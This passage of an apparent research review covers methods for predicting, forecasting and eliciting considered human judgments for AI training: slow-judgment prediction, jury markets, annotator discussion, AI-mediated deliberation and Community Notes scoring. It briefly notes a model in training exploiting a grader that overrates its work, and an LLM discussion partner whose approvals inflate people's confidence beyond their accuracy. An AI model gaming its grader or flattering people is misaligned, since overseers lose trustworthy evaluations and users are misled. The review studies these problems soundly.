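| Hierarchical regression | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| SVD | 0.124 | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.112 |
| Nearest matches | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Average answer, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

The best algorithm barely beat a constant guess on the politicians' statements. The constant guess's error of 0.137 means that it was typically off by 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the regression reduced this to 0.35. The regression did better on Fermi questions, where the typical error fell from 0.37 to 0.31. With 3% of the slow judgments, the best algorithms kept roughly two thirds of their small advantage over the constant guess. The test was harder than many real applications would be, because the team usually removed the same person's first answer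 to the test question and always removed the second.

The last row shows what an algorithm could achieve if it were given the truth of each statement and predicted the average probability that people gave to true or false ones. This beat every algorithm on the politicians' statements, which suggests that a model with more knowledge of the world would have helped. On Fermi questions, the regression did better than this when it had all the slow judgments, presumably because people make the same mistakes on the same questions. Predicting what people will conclude is different from finding the truth, so an algorithm that predicted everyone would be certain of the correct answer had errors of 0.242 and 0.216, far worse than always guessing 50%.

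Several things made the data unsuitable. Slow judgments were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the team had hoped, so there was little change to predict. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the team could not rule out that the best two thirds were all equally skilled, so collaborative filtering had little to learn from. There were also too few questions for an algorithm to learn to predict from a question's wording how difficult people would find it, and the language models the team tried overfitted the data.

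The last problem has eased because current language models contain a great deal of knowledge that can be applied to a new question. The first remains, since a few minutes' thought is a weak substitute for days of research. The team recommended tasks that need more work and in which each bit of extra work improves the answer a little. It also suggested questions without a factual answer. It tried one such task, asking researchers how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. Extra time can change judgments on questions of this kind too. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) cites earlier research in which a forced delay made people apply a rule more literally, perhaps because it gave them time to suppress a moral reaction.

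### Forecasting a researcher's verdict

Ought had also suggested paying people for signals that help predict the right reward, such as a good guess at it. A 2019 trial used this idea to extend the work of Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the factual claims in books. She picked ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution, including that Britain's laws favoured industry more than those of continental Europe. Forecasters then predicted how accurate she would judge each claim to be after researching it for about 45 minutes.

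The organisers drew eight of the ten claims at random, and Van Nostrand spent six hours researching them. Forecasters earned a fixed fee plus a bonus for predicting her verdicts better than the group's combined forecast did. They didn't know which claims she would research, so they had a reason to work on all ten. She could use the sources they had found, but the organisers first removed the forecasters' predictions and opinions to avoid influencing her. When she saw the predictions afterwards, she changed none of her verdicts.

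Nineteen forecasters came from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting. Their average forecast scored about as well as putting 70% on the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. Van Nostrand's own initial estimates, made in three minutes per claim, scored about as badly as putting 5% on the correct answer, and so did the forecasts of a group of online crowd workers. The crowd workers were not told who would judge the claims, and they put in less effort, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two groups' abilities.

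The organisers wanted to save Van Nostrand's time, and the trial suggests that forecasters could replace much of it, but using them did not save money. A combined forecast from the nineteen forecasters cost about 20% more per claim than her own research, and the organisers estimated that each dollar spent on forecasters bought a little under three quarters as much information as a dollar spent on her. Most of the information came from the first two forecasts on each claim, so a smaller group might have been much cheaper. These figures are rough because the trial had only eight claims and one evaluator, and the comparison group was added after the first results. They also leave out the organisers' time.

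The method could cover more claims without more research. If Van Nostrand still investigated eight claims out of a hundred, each forecast would be less likely to count, so the bonus for the claims that did count would have to rise to keep forecasters interested. The prize money would therefore grow with the number of claims.

The organiser could instead hire several researchers and pay them according to how useful their work seemed. This would reward a clear explanation or an unexpected discovery, whereas a forecaster earns money only by predicting the evaluator's judgment. A forecaster who knows that the evaluator has a blind spot does best to predict her mistake, and one with evidence she will not find cannot profit from it unless they can get it to her. But the organiser can average and score forecasts automatically, so strangers can take part without anyone reading a report from each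 of them.

### Deep Funding: predicting a jury

Deep Funding is applying the same idea on a larger scale to fund software for Ethereum. It divides money between open-source projects according to what expert jurors would say each was worth. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes a 2025 trial in which jurors made about 700 comparisons among 45 projects. Thirty models competed to predict the comparisons, and the winner's predictions determined how a pool of money was divided. A later round of $350,000 covers 98 projects and uses market prices instead, and traders gain or lose money according to the jurors' verdicts. In the version described in *Deep Funding*, the organisers periodically spot-check some of the markets.

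The jurors have been the weakest part. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the developer of the jury app, reports that jurors in the trial disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. They also exaggerated the differences between projects. The median juror's ratio between two projects was 5 to 1, but the weights that best fitted all the comparisons implied a median of only 1.8 to 1. One juror rated a project 999 times as valuable as another, which helped give it about a quarter of all the funding. A more careful app with a public launch attracted only about 20 jurors who completed the task. The best data came from sessions in which an organiser sat with an expert and talked through the questions.

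The new app also showed jurors an AI model's recommendation beside each comparison, based on an existing set of weights. The developer had told the model to depart from those weights less than 10% of the time. Jurors found the recommendations helpful, and seeing them may well have reduced exaggeration. But the jurors' verdicts are no longer an independent check on predictions, because a juror who accepts a recommendation confirms the weights behind it. Van Nostrand's organisers had removed the forecasts from her notes to prevent this.

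Some entrants optimised for the scoring formula. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, one writes that his model directly optimises the leaderboard score by finding the weights most consistent with the published comparisons, rather than trying to predict the jurors' taste. This is legitimate in a contest and might predict well, but the model uses no information about the projects themselves, so it cannot help assess a project that the jurors have not compared.

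The organisers argue that a market deters manipulation, because a project that bids up its own price loses money to traders who know the price is too high. But the loss deters the project only if it is larger than the grant it gains. One percentage point of the round is worth $3,500, and traders had placed only about $1,500 in total at the time of the organisers' update.

### Distilling deliberation into a model

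In 2018 the best algorithms predicted people's judgments mainly from other people's judgments, which don't exist for a new question. A language model can use the text of the question itself, which makes distillation more practical. A model trained on a few thousand slow judgments could produce similar judgments on cases that nobody has examined.

Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* presents this as one step in iterated distillation and amplification. A person first answers questions slowly, with help from tools or other people, and a fast model is trained to predict those answers. The person then uses copies of the model as assistants, which should improve the next set of slow answers, and those answers are used to train the next model. Evans and colleagues saw a safety advantage in such a system, which could make thousands of judgments a second while staying closer to human reasoning than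 a system that pursues a goal of its own. Their argument assumes that the fast model preserves what was good about the slow judgments. Otherwise, its errors pass into the next round through the assistants. Random audits are one way to find them.

The form of the question strongly affects how well current models predict considered judgments. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, experts compared pieces of work from their own occupation, spending more than an hour on each comparison on average. A model trained to imitate them agreed with an expert 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. In *MKA* (2026), raters decided whether a piece of work met specific requirements, most of them factual, numerical or structural. A model agreed with the raters on 96.2% of decisions, and the raters agreed with one another on 99.8%.

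Checklists make judgments easier to predict, but someone has to decide what goes on them. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had people independently write marking schemes for business cases. On average, the schemes had 10.7 items, and any two differed in length by 3.6. Model and human scores fell within ten percentage points of each other 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for two humans. But when annotators looked at the model's scores, they rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. A developer who asks experts to approve a model's verdicts will therefore get a more favorable result than one who asks for the experts' verdicts first.

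Disagreement between people also limits what such a test can measure. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three evaluators with a background in tax law graded 20 statements and all agreed on only three. A model's grades still closely followed their average, so it predicted the group well, but an average may not match any single expert's view, as with the ratings of mental-health conversations.

All these tests measured agreement on existing work. A model in training would search for work that the grader overrates, as Kenton and colleagues' model did with its judge, so the grader's agreement with experts could fall quickly. Having experts judge a random sample of the new outputs would reveal any drop and provide examples for retraining the grader. If each comparison takes an hour, 200 a week would occupy about five experts full time.

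A developer might hope to replace the experts too, by having models carry out the slow process. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that discussion among three small models from different companies produced better answers than pooling their separate answers. The tasks included an expert evaluation with a human verdict as the standard. Models did worse at reproducing how a particular public changes its mind. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built model agents from the survey records of real people and compared them with a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens, who had spent three days discussing whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed, and debating in groups of six did not consistently bring them closer to the panel than reasoning alone.

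## Discussion among the people who label data

Van Nostrand researched her claims alone, and Deep Funding's jurors each compared projects on their own. In most crowd labelling, several workers also label an item without seeing one another's answers, and the most common answer becomes the label.

A good reason to keep workers apart is that a majority vote can be more accurate than a single worker when the workers' errors are unrelated. If each of five workers has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68% of the time. With 25 workers, this rises to 85%. This is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes. But if an item is so misleading that each worker has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 25 only 15%, so buying more labels makes the result worse. Discussion gives a worker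 who has spotted the answer a chance to convince the others, but afterwards their errors are no longer unrelated.

### MicroTalk: a single counter-argument

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) tried this on a task that produces training data for software that extracts facts from text. Workers read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a certain person had lived in a certain place. The rules are not always obvious. Working in a city does not count as living there, but holding national office counts as having lived in the country.

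Each worker first gives an answer. If nobody has defended that answer yet, the worker also writes a justification for it. If someone has already defended the opposite answer, the worker reads that argument and may switch. The system stores the arguments, so workers don't need to be online at the same time. One sentence was a complaint that Bush and his secretary of state had little interest in compromise. A worker who saw nothing in it about Bush living in the United States might then read the argument that a man with a secretary of state must hold national office, which the rules count as living in the country.

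In one experiment, 51 workers who only gave answers were right 59% of the time. Another 116 also had to justify their answers and then read a counter-argument. They were right 66% of the time before reading it and 71% afterward, so more than half of the gain came before the counter-argument. The team could not rule out that the longer task had put off weaker workers.

The team then compared the complete workflow with plain voting at equal cost, using answers from 37 workers in MicroTalk and 68 who only voted. With up to $1.20 per sentence, MicroTalk reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for expectation maximisation, an algorithm that estimates each worker's reliability from patterns of agreement and weights votes by it. The algorithm fails when most workers make the same mistake, because it rates the few who are right as unreliable. Plain voting stopped improving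 after three or four workers.

The 84% depended on a filter that kept only workers whose practice justifications had scored high for complexity on a readability formula. All 20 test sentences expressed the relation, so anything that made workers more likely to say yes would also have raised accuracy.

### Cicero: a live argument

In a live discussion, workers can respond to each other's particular mistakes, which a stored argument doesn't allow. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) paired workers who had given different answers and let them argue in a chat window. A worker who changes sides may next be paired with someone who still holds the old view, so one person with a good argument can gradually win over a majority.

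The team gave the rules short names that workers could cite, trained workers to recognise a good justification, and admitted only those who passed a test. The team had tried MicroTalk's readability filter in a pilot, but it shrank the pool of workers without improving the work.

Chen and colleagues recruited 102 workers. On 23 difficult sentences from the same relation task, accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among the 38 who argued live, and by 6.8 points among 12 who used a version of MicroTalk. When the team combined several workers' answers, Cicero's were about five points more accurate than MicroTalk's, even after allowing for Cicero's higher cost. In the earlier experiments, the accuracy of plain voting levelled off at about 65% on similar sentences.

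The second task was a word puzzle with up to ten possible answers, so a stored argument would have to refute every alternative. In one puzzle, workers had to find the word related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". "Business" is too close to "corporation" and a "knot" is a unit of speed, which leaves "card". Among 12 workers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. This is probably close to the most that discussion can achieve, because the puzzles had a single best answer that someone could demonstrate and there was no comparison group.

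Chen and colleagues also read the transcripts to see why people changed their answers. On the relation task, 79% of the changes happened because an argument about the case convinced the worker, and 18% because the worker learned something about the rules. Workers who had argued later did slightly better on new sentences, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### Disagreements that discussion cannot resolve

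MicroTalk and Cicero assume that each question has one correct answer. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) compared the relation task with deciding whether an Amazon review is sarcastic, which may not have one correct answer. The main experiment had 316 workers and 40 texts for each task. Workers labelled texts alone, then joined groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They discussed each text in two rounds an hour apart. Each worker then privately chose one of the two labels or marked the case "irresolvable".

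A disagreement counted as resolved if everyone still in the group chose the same label. The workers' explanations for the disagreement predicted resolution better than the task (sarcasm or relations), which made no clear difference once the team's statistical model accounted for the explanations. In the model, the odds of resolution were about a ninth as high when every member thought the case was subjective as when none did. They were about a quarter as high when every member blamed a vague definition, or when every member blamed contradictory evidence in the text. However, workers gave their explanations after the discussion, so some groups may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

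According to workers' comments, in successful discussions someone pointed out an overlooked detail, gave an example or exposed an assumption that the sentence did not support. Some workers concluded that whether a sentence was sarcastic just depended on how people saw it.

Discussion raised the quality of individual labels on the relation task, measured by the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses. Two smaller groups also reconsidered their labels, one after seeing how others had voted and the other with no new information, and neither improved detectably. The score excluded labels that workers had changed to "irresolvable", so it would overstate the benefit of discussion if those were the hardest cases. The team did not compare its results with a majority vote, because it wanted to know how individuals changed their minds.

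Groups in which everyone wrote about the same amount were less likely to agree, and less likely to be right when they did. This fits a discussion in which one person has noticed something and explains it while the others listen. Talkative members who pressured the others into agreeing could also explain why uneven groups agreed more often, but there is no obvious reason why that would make their answers more accurate.

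### A language model as the other person

Getting several people online at the same time is difficult. Schaekermann and colleagues lost about a fifth of their workers before the last stage and had to discard 110 of 418 groups. Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, replaced the human discussion partners with Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model from 2024. Their 133 participants each labelled one review and one relation sentence from the 2018 study, then discussed both with the model and labelled them again.

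The model was told to act as a Socratic questioner. It asked for the reasons behind a label, looked for gaps in them, and either approved the label or invited the participant to revise it. It was supposed to stay neutral and not use outside knowledge, so any alternative reading had to come from the participant. A typical question was whether any part of the review could be read as ironic.

Accuracy on relation sentences with a known answer rose from 53.5% to 64.8%, or from 38 correct labels to 46 out of only 71. All of the improvement came from sentences that did not express the relation, where correct labels rose from 20 to 29 out of 45. On sentences that did express it, correct labels fell from 18 to 17 out of 26. The model sometimes told people that a relation had to be stated outright, when the rules allow some inferences. This was its most harmful error, and it also pushed people toward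 answering that the relation was absent. Khadar and colleagues say this error was rare and that the model more often corrected misunderstandings, but a push toward that answer would lower accuracy on a set where most sentences expressed the relation.

The share of labels given with high confidence rose from 57.5% to 85.3% across both tasks, a much larger increase than the one in accuracy. Approval was the model's most common type of message, and one participant felt more confident because they thought the chatbot had understood the distinction. If a developer gave confident labels extra weight in training, that weight would partly reflect how pleasant the conversation had been.

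The study by Khadar and colleagues had no control group. It compared its results with the 2018 data, where accuracy rose only from 47.2% to 48.9%, but those data include sentences that nobody discussed because people already agreed. In MicroTalk, workers gained about seven points just from having to justify their answers, so writing a justification, without any discussion, might have produced much of the improvement that Khadar and colleagues found.

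A human partner has their own opinion and may have noticed something the first person would never think to look for, while the model in this study could only ask questions. Khadar and colleagues add that language models lean towards majority views, and that participants could ignore the model or eventually persuade it. One participant called it an echo chamber. A conversation between two people also gives the developer two revised labels and shows whether they still disagree, whereas a conversation with a neutral questioner gives one label and no opposing view.

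Models discussing labels with each other have been poor substitutes for experts. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) had model agents deliberate over labels that experts had chosen independently, and the agents reached only about half of the conclusions that the experts had reached together. In another test, GPT-4o labelled 825 utterances in two roles based on the experts. The two roles' labels differed on 110 utterances, and debate settled 100 of them, but accuracy on the 110 was only 21.8%. Switching models changed the labels more than switching roles did. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* likewise found that copies of one model gained nothing from talking to each other.

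Models may be more useful for finding the cases that people should discuss. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of the models it tested disagreed on 10–20% of the items in a safety dataset. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that crowd workers disagreed most on the texts that divided models, and that models agreed with the original human coders more than crowd workers did. A crowd's majority vote is therefore no longer the obvious cheap alternative to discussion. But choosing cases by disagreement misses errors that everyone shares, just as a comment that every bettor misjudged would never reach a moderator.

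### The price of an argument

The figures below are for one person and one item. Those for Cicero and the two later studies are rough calculations from total pay and time, and exclude the cost of training workers and running software.

| Method | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer, in Drapeau and colleagues' comparison | 45 seconds | $0.05 |
| MicroTalk | 75 seconds | $0.05 to $0.15, plus up to $0.10 in bonuses |
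| Cicero, relation task | about 4 minutes, plus the first answer | about $0.60 |
| Schaekermann and colleagues | at least 6 minutes | at least $0.60, plus up to $0.50 in bonuses |
| Khadar and colleagues | about 8 minutes | $2.50 |

The Socratic partner looks expensive partly because its participants earned about $15 an hour, more than twice the rate in the two earlier studies, and because their pay also covered a final survey. It reduced waiting and coordination but not the time people spent working.

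In Cicero, one answer reached through discussion costs as much as twelve given without it. Chen and colleagues concede that a larger set of noisy labels may be better value for an ordinary training set, because a model can average out random errors. Errors that most workers share do not average out, so discussion makes more sense for test sets, high-stakes decisions and the small audited samples used to correct a cheaper judge, where one wrong label affects many others.

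### Conformity or better reasons?

The main objection to letting annotators talk to each other is that they may adopt the view of the majority or of the most confident person, which would raise agreement without improving accuracy. In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), annotators met every week to discuss examples and agreed more than workers in an ordinary labelling job. Higher agreement alone doesn't show whether the annotators understood the examples better or conformed.

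Cases where the majority starts out wrong are more informative, because conformity would make the error worse. *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (Mercier and Claidière, 2021) describes an earlier experiment with logical and mathematical problems. A majority had the right answer in three of 12 groups before discussion and in all 12 afterwards. People who could see their neighbours' answers but not talk improved more slowly. Mercier and Claidière then tested 1,958 visitors to a French science festival, in groups of up to about 200. Discussion improved individual answers to logical and factual problems, and either improved the groups' combined answers or left them unchanged.

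People who label data can seldom prove an answer correct, as they could with a logic puzzle. *Getting it right* (Burdea and Woon, 2025) reports an experiment closer to labelling, in which small groups voted on whether statements about politics and general knowledge were true, with or without chatting first. Chatting made groups more accurate on hard statements, where people tended to start out wrong, and less accurate on easy ones. Simple conformity would have had the opposite effect, because it strengthens whatever most people already think. The loss on easy statements suggests that talking can create doubt about a correct answer. MicroTalk and Cicero used only difficult items, so their gains may not carry over to a whole dataset.

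Schaekermann and colleagues tested for conformity. In 136 groups that began with two people against one, the majority's answer prevailed about half the time, and the team concluded that its workflow discouraged groupthink. But the other half includes groups that never agreed, so the test does not show how often the lone dissenter won. The pay also favoured agreement, because workers expected a bonus only if the whole group chose the expert's answer, and a dissenter who held out alone was certain to lose it. The better evidence against conformity is that workers who saw the votes without discussing them did not become more accurate, although there were only 26 of them.

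Bad arguments seem to be a greater danger than peer pressure. In an early version of MicroTalk, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer after reading a poor argument as corrected a wrong one. The researchers later wrote some of the counter-arguments themselves. Workers switched 46% of the time after reading these better-written arguments, compared with 20% after reading other workers' arguments, but there was no detectable difference in how often a switch was a correction. This is a reason for caution about letting a fluent model argue for a label.

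Discussion can also go wrong when the group gives widely shared evidence too much weight. The theoretical paper *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* finds four kinds of situation in which discussion makes majorities less reliable for this reason. If four of five annotators misread the same sentence in the instructions, a vote counts that one mistake four times. Discussion may reveal that all four relied on the same misreading, or it may spread the mistake to the fifth annotator.

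A group's instructions also affect how well it does. Barrera-Lemarchand, Charreau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 240 people, described in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*. Groups told to break a problem into parts did better than groups told to combine their first guesses. For annotators, this would mean asking which rule applies and what in the text satisfies it before asking for a label.

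### What to store when people still disagree

Part of the disagreement is about the instructions, and resolving that part one item at a time is wasteful. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers discussed about 50 trial items with annotators and revised the guidelines before having five people label each item independently. The paper treats the remaining disagreement as genuine because all five gave different labels only about 1% of the time. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time.

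Detailed written definitions are another option. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people and three models applied the same definitions to conversations. On the definition of non-violent crime, the people disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations and the models on 84. Some of the people had chosen a neighbouring category instead of applying the definition. The models' agreement suggests that careless reading caused some of the human disagreement, though it does not show that the models were right.

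A single label is enough for cases that annotators resolve by clearing up misunderstandings, but it discards information when they still disagree. If three of five annotators still think a review is sarcastic, a classifier trained on the majority label scores best by predicting a probability of sarcasm as close to 100% as possible. A classifier trained on the distribution of labels with the logarithmic score does best by predicting 60%, just as a forecaster does best under that score by reporting an honest probability.

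A distribution of labels also shows where an automated judge needs supervision. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) kept five human labels for each turn of a conversation. A model judge giving yes-or-no verdicts matched the most common label 93% of the time when all five people agreed, but only about 76% of the time when at most two agreed. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), on content moderation, warns that models trained without this variation can discriminate against minorities, whose judgments of what is offensive may differ from the majority's.

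The labels people gave before the discussion are also worth keeping. Once five people have talked to one another, their opinions are no longer independent, and you can't tell from the final labels alone whether they all agreed from the start or one member persuaded the rest. If annotators will also see a model's suggestion, they should see it after giving their first label. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) showed annotators the model's answers only after they had given their own, to avoid anchoring them.

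The distribution still does not explain why people disagreed. A three-to-two vote may mean that the definition of sarcasm is vague, that the review is ambiguous or that two people missed a joke, and each problem needs a different remedy. Schaekermann and colleagues therefore published the discussions with the original and revised labels, the workers' confidence, the passages they had highlighted and their reasons for the disagreement. They cite earlier work in which highlighted evidence helped models learn to classify text and images. If a developer later changes the definition of sarcasm, the stored arguments also show which labels depended on the old one, so annotators need to discuss only those cases again. Developers need to handle these records carefully, because annotators may reveal personal details when they explain a judgment, and Khadar and colleagues warn that a large collection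 of arguments could help someone run a persuasion campaign.

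## Group deliberation on questions of value

If annotators disagree even after a long discussion, for example about how warm a chatbot should be with a suicidal user, the developer still has to decide how the model should behave. The developer can train on the majority's choice or look for an answer that both camps would accept. Several systems attempt the latter by collecting approval from people who disagree with one another and treating wide approval as the mark of a good answer. These systems do not compare the result with ground truth, so an answer that every side approves can still rest on a factual mistake.

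### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is a pair of language models from Google DeepMind that writes statements for a divided group to endorse. Its name refers to Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people, who discussed British policy questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

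1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A reward model reads one member's opinion at a time and predicts how that member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to decide which candidates to show. The members rank these themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
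5. Each member privately criticises the winning statement. The language model drafts revised statements, the members rank them, and each member finally chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

The reward model makes a separate prediction for each person, whereas the usual kind predicts one score for everybody. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had built an earlier system without the criticism step and trained it on people's ratings of its own drafts. Its reward model learned which of two statements a person would agree with more, given what that person had written. The team trained the drafting model on statements that people had rated highly for quality, ignoring their agreement ratings so that the drafts would keep expressing a range of positions. The study involved 3,211 people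 and cost about £46,000.

The forerunner combined members' predicted scores with a formula from welfare economics. If u₁ to uₙ are the scores, the value of a statement to the group is

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much weight the least satisfied members get. At α = 0 the formula gives the average score, and as α grows it approaches the lowest score. Suppose five people score statement A at 7, 7, 7, 2 and 2, and statement B at 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4. A wins on average score, 5.0 to 4.6, but B wins on lowest score, 4 to 2.

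Averaging scores gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the two people who dislike A exaggerate by scoring it at 1 and B at 7, the averages become 4.6 and 5.8, and B wins. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for using rankings in the later system. A ranking records only that three people prefer A and two prefer B, however strongly they claim to feel. The voting rule also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. But rankings do not protect a minority, because A now wins even though the majority would have been fairly happy with B. The minority has to rely on the criticism step, or on a draft that suits both sides better than either A or B.

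Bakker and colleagues found that the choice of α made no reliable difference to the average or lowest agreement. They suggest that the winning drafts already took both minority and majority views into account.

### Preference and changes of opinion

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and had one member of each group mediate. The mediators received training and a generous bonus for each statement their group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the team controlled for length (the machine's averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105). The mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the machine could revise a statement after criticism, so the result does not show that the machine would beat an experienced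 mediator.

Criticism improved the statements. In three larger groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put work into it. To test this, the team had another 245 people write criticisms and then judge two sets of new statements, one drafted with the criticisms and one without. These people preferred the statements drafted with the criticisms.

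The team measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of the question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first of the three large samples, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement. Opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, which suggests that mediation matters more than who does it. Even so, after 60% of rounds, participants said their view had not changed.

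In a further trial, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population met online for an hour a week over three weeks. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no expert testimony, and the machine does not check facts. Discussion among annotators can be judged by whether it makes factual labels more accurate, but no comparable test exists for these changes of opinion.

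### Approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes works on a much larger scale. Users of X, formerly Twitter, write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other users rate them. The notes are mostly about facts, but deciding whether a note is fair and worth showing takes judgment. In the pilot, X displayed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings. As Mohammadi et al. (2026) recount, contributors tended to favour notes written by their own side, so X adopted a rule that rewards agreement across viewpoints.

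A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The algorithm predicts each rating with the formula

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the baseline for all ratings and i_u is the rater's general generosity. The numbers f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the approval that viewpoint does not explain, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm infers everyone's position from the ratings alone. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the method under the programme's original name, points out that the algorithm does not need to sort people into fixed groups.

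The algorithm looks for the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refits the basic model on 212.9 million ratings, with a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each i and 0.03 times the square of each f. The penalty for a high helpfulness score is therefore five times the penalty for an equally extreme viewpoint, so the algorithm attributes approval to shared viewpoint wherever the ratings allow.

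The table gives an invented example with 20 raters per note. To keep the arithmetic simple, it assumes a baseline of 0.3, equally generous raters, and two camps already placed at +1 and −1.

| Note | "Helpful" from the first camp | "Helpful" from the second camp | Overall | Viewpoint (f_n) | Helpfulness score (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 15 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
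| C | 20 of 20 | no ratings | 100% | 0.58 | 0.12 |

The publication Indicator reports a threshold of 0.4 for showing a note, so only A would appear, though the live system applies several further checks. B has as many helpful ratings as A, but most came from the larger camp. C has the most approval but the lowest score, because nobody from the other camp has rated it and the algorithm attributes most of its approval to viewpoint.

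### Training a model to write notes

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed using these ratings to train models that write notes. They called the method reinforcement learning from community feedback, though *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses that name for training on citations. A reward model predicts how people with various viewpoints would rate a draft. The formula above converts the predicted ratings into an expected helpfulness score, which is the reward. A draft like C would get the lowest reward under this method, whereas a reward model trained on pooled ratings would give it the highest.

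X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025 but left all the rating to people. The most productive AI writer is X's own Community Writer, which Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. It drafts notes with two versions of the language model Grok, one of them further trained on Community Notes data. Other models trained on past outcomes select which posts to work on, reject weak drafts and delete notes that early raters dislike.

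In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved for display, while using only 22% of the ratings. With AI writers included, the number of notes shown per day grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. But on 30% of the posts with an approved note, only people had proposed notes.

These figures do not measure how much the training helped, because they cover the whole system, including its choice of posts and its deletions, and do not separate the trained version of Grok from the ordinary one. Miller and colleagues say only that the training drew on what people had previously found helpful, so it may differ from the 2025 proposal.

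AI models can also write well-rated notes without such training. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) gave standard models instructions and a search tool, let them write 1,614 notes on X over three months, and compared these with 1,332 human notes using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI notes scored about 10 points higher among raters in the political centre and on the left, but only about one point higher among those on the right.

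X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes (13% against 18%), probably because AI writers could see a post only after users had flagged it, so their notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When the researchers used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores (0.21 against 0.18). But raters were more likely to call the AI notes unnecessary, often because the model had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Training on ratings might correct this, since raters label the fault directly. To test this, a developer would need to compare trained and untrained AI writers on the same posts with the same filters.

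### A constitution based on public votes

Collective Constitutional AI collects approval for general principles that a developer then uses to train a model, whereas the Habermas Machine and Community Notes collect approval for individual texts. Collective Constitutional AI builds on Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and compares answers against a written list of principles, so developers need fewer human ratings.

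In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI system's behaviour and vote on one another's proposals. According to *C3AI* (2025), the team used the votes to select proposals, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. This model showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles on a test covering nine social categories, and did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

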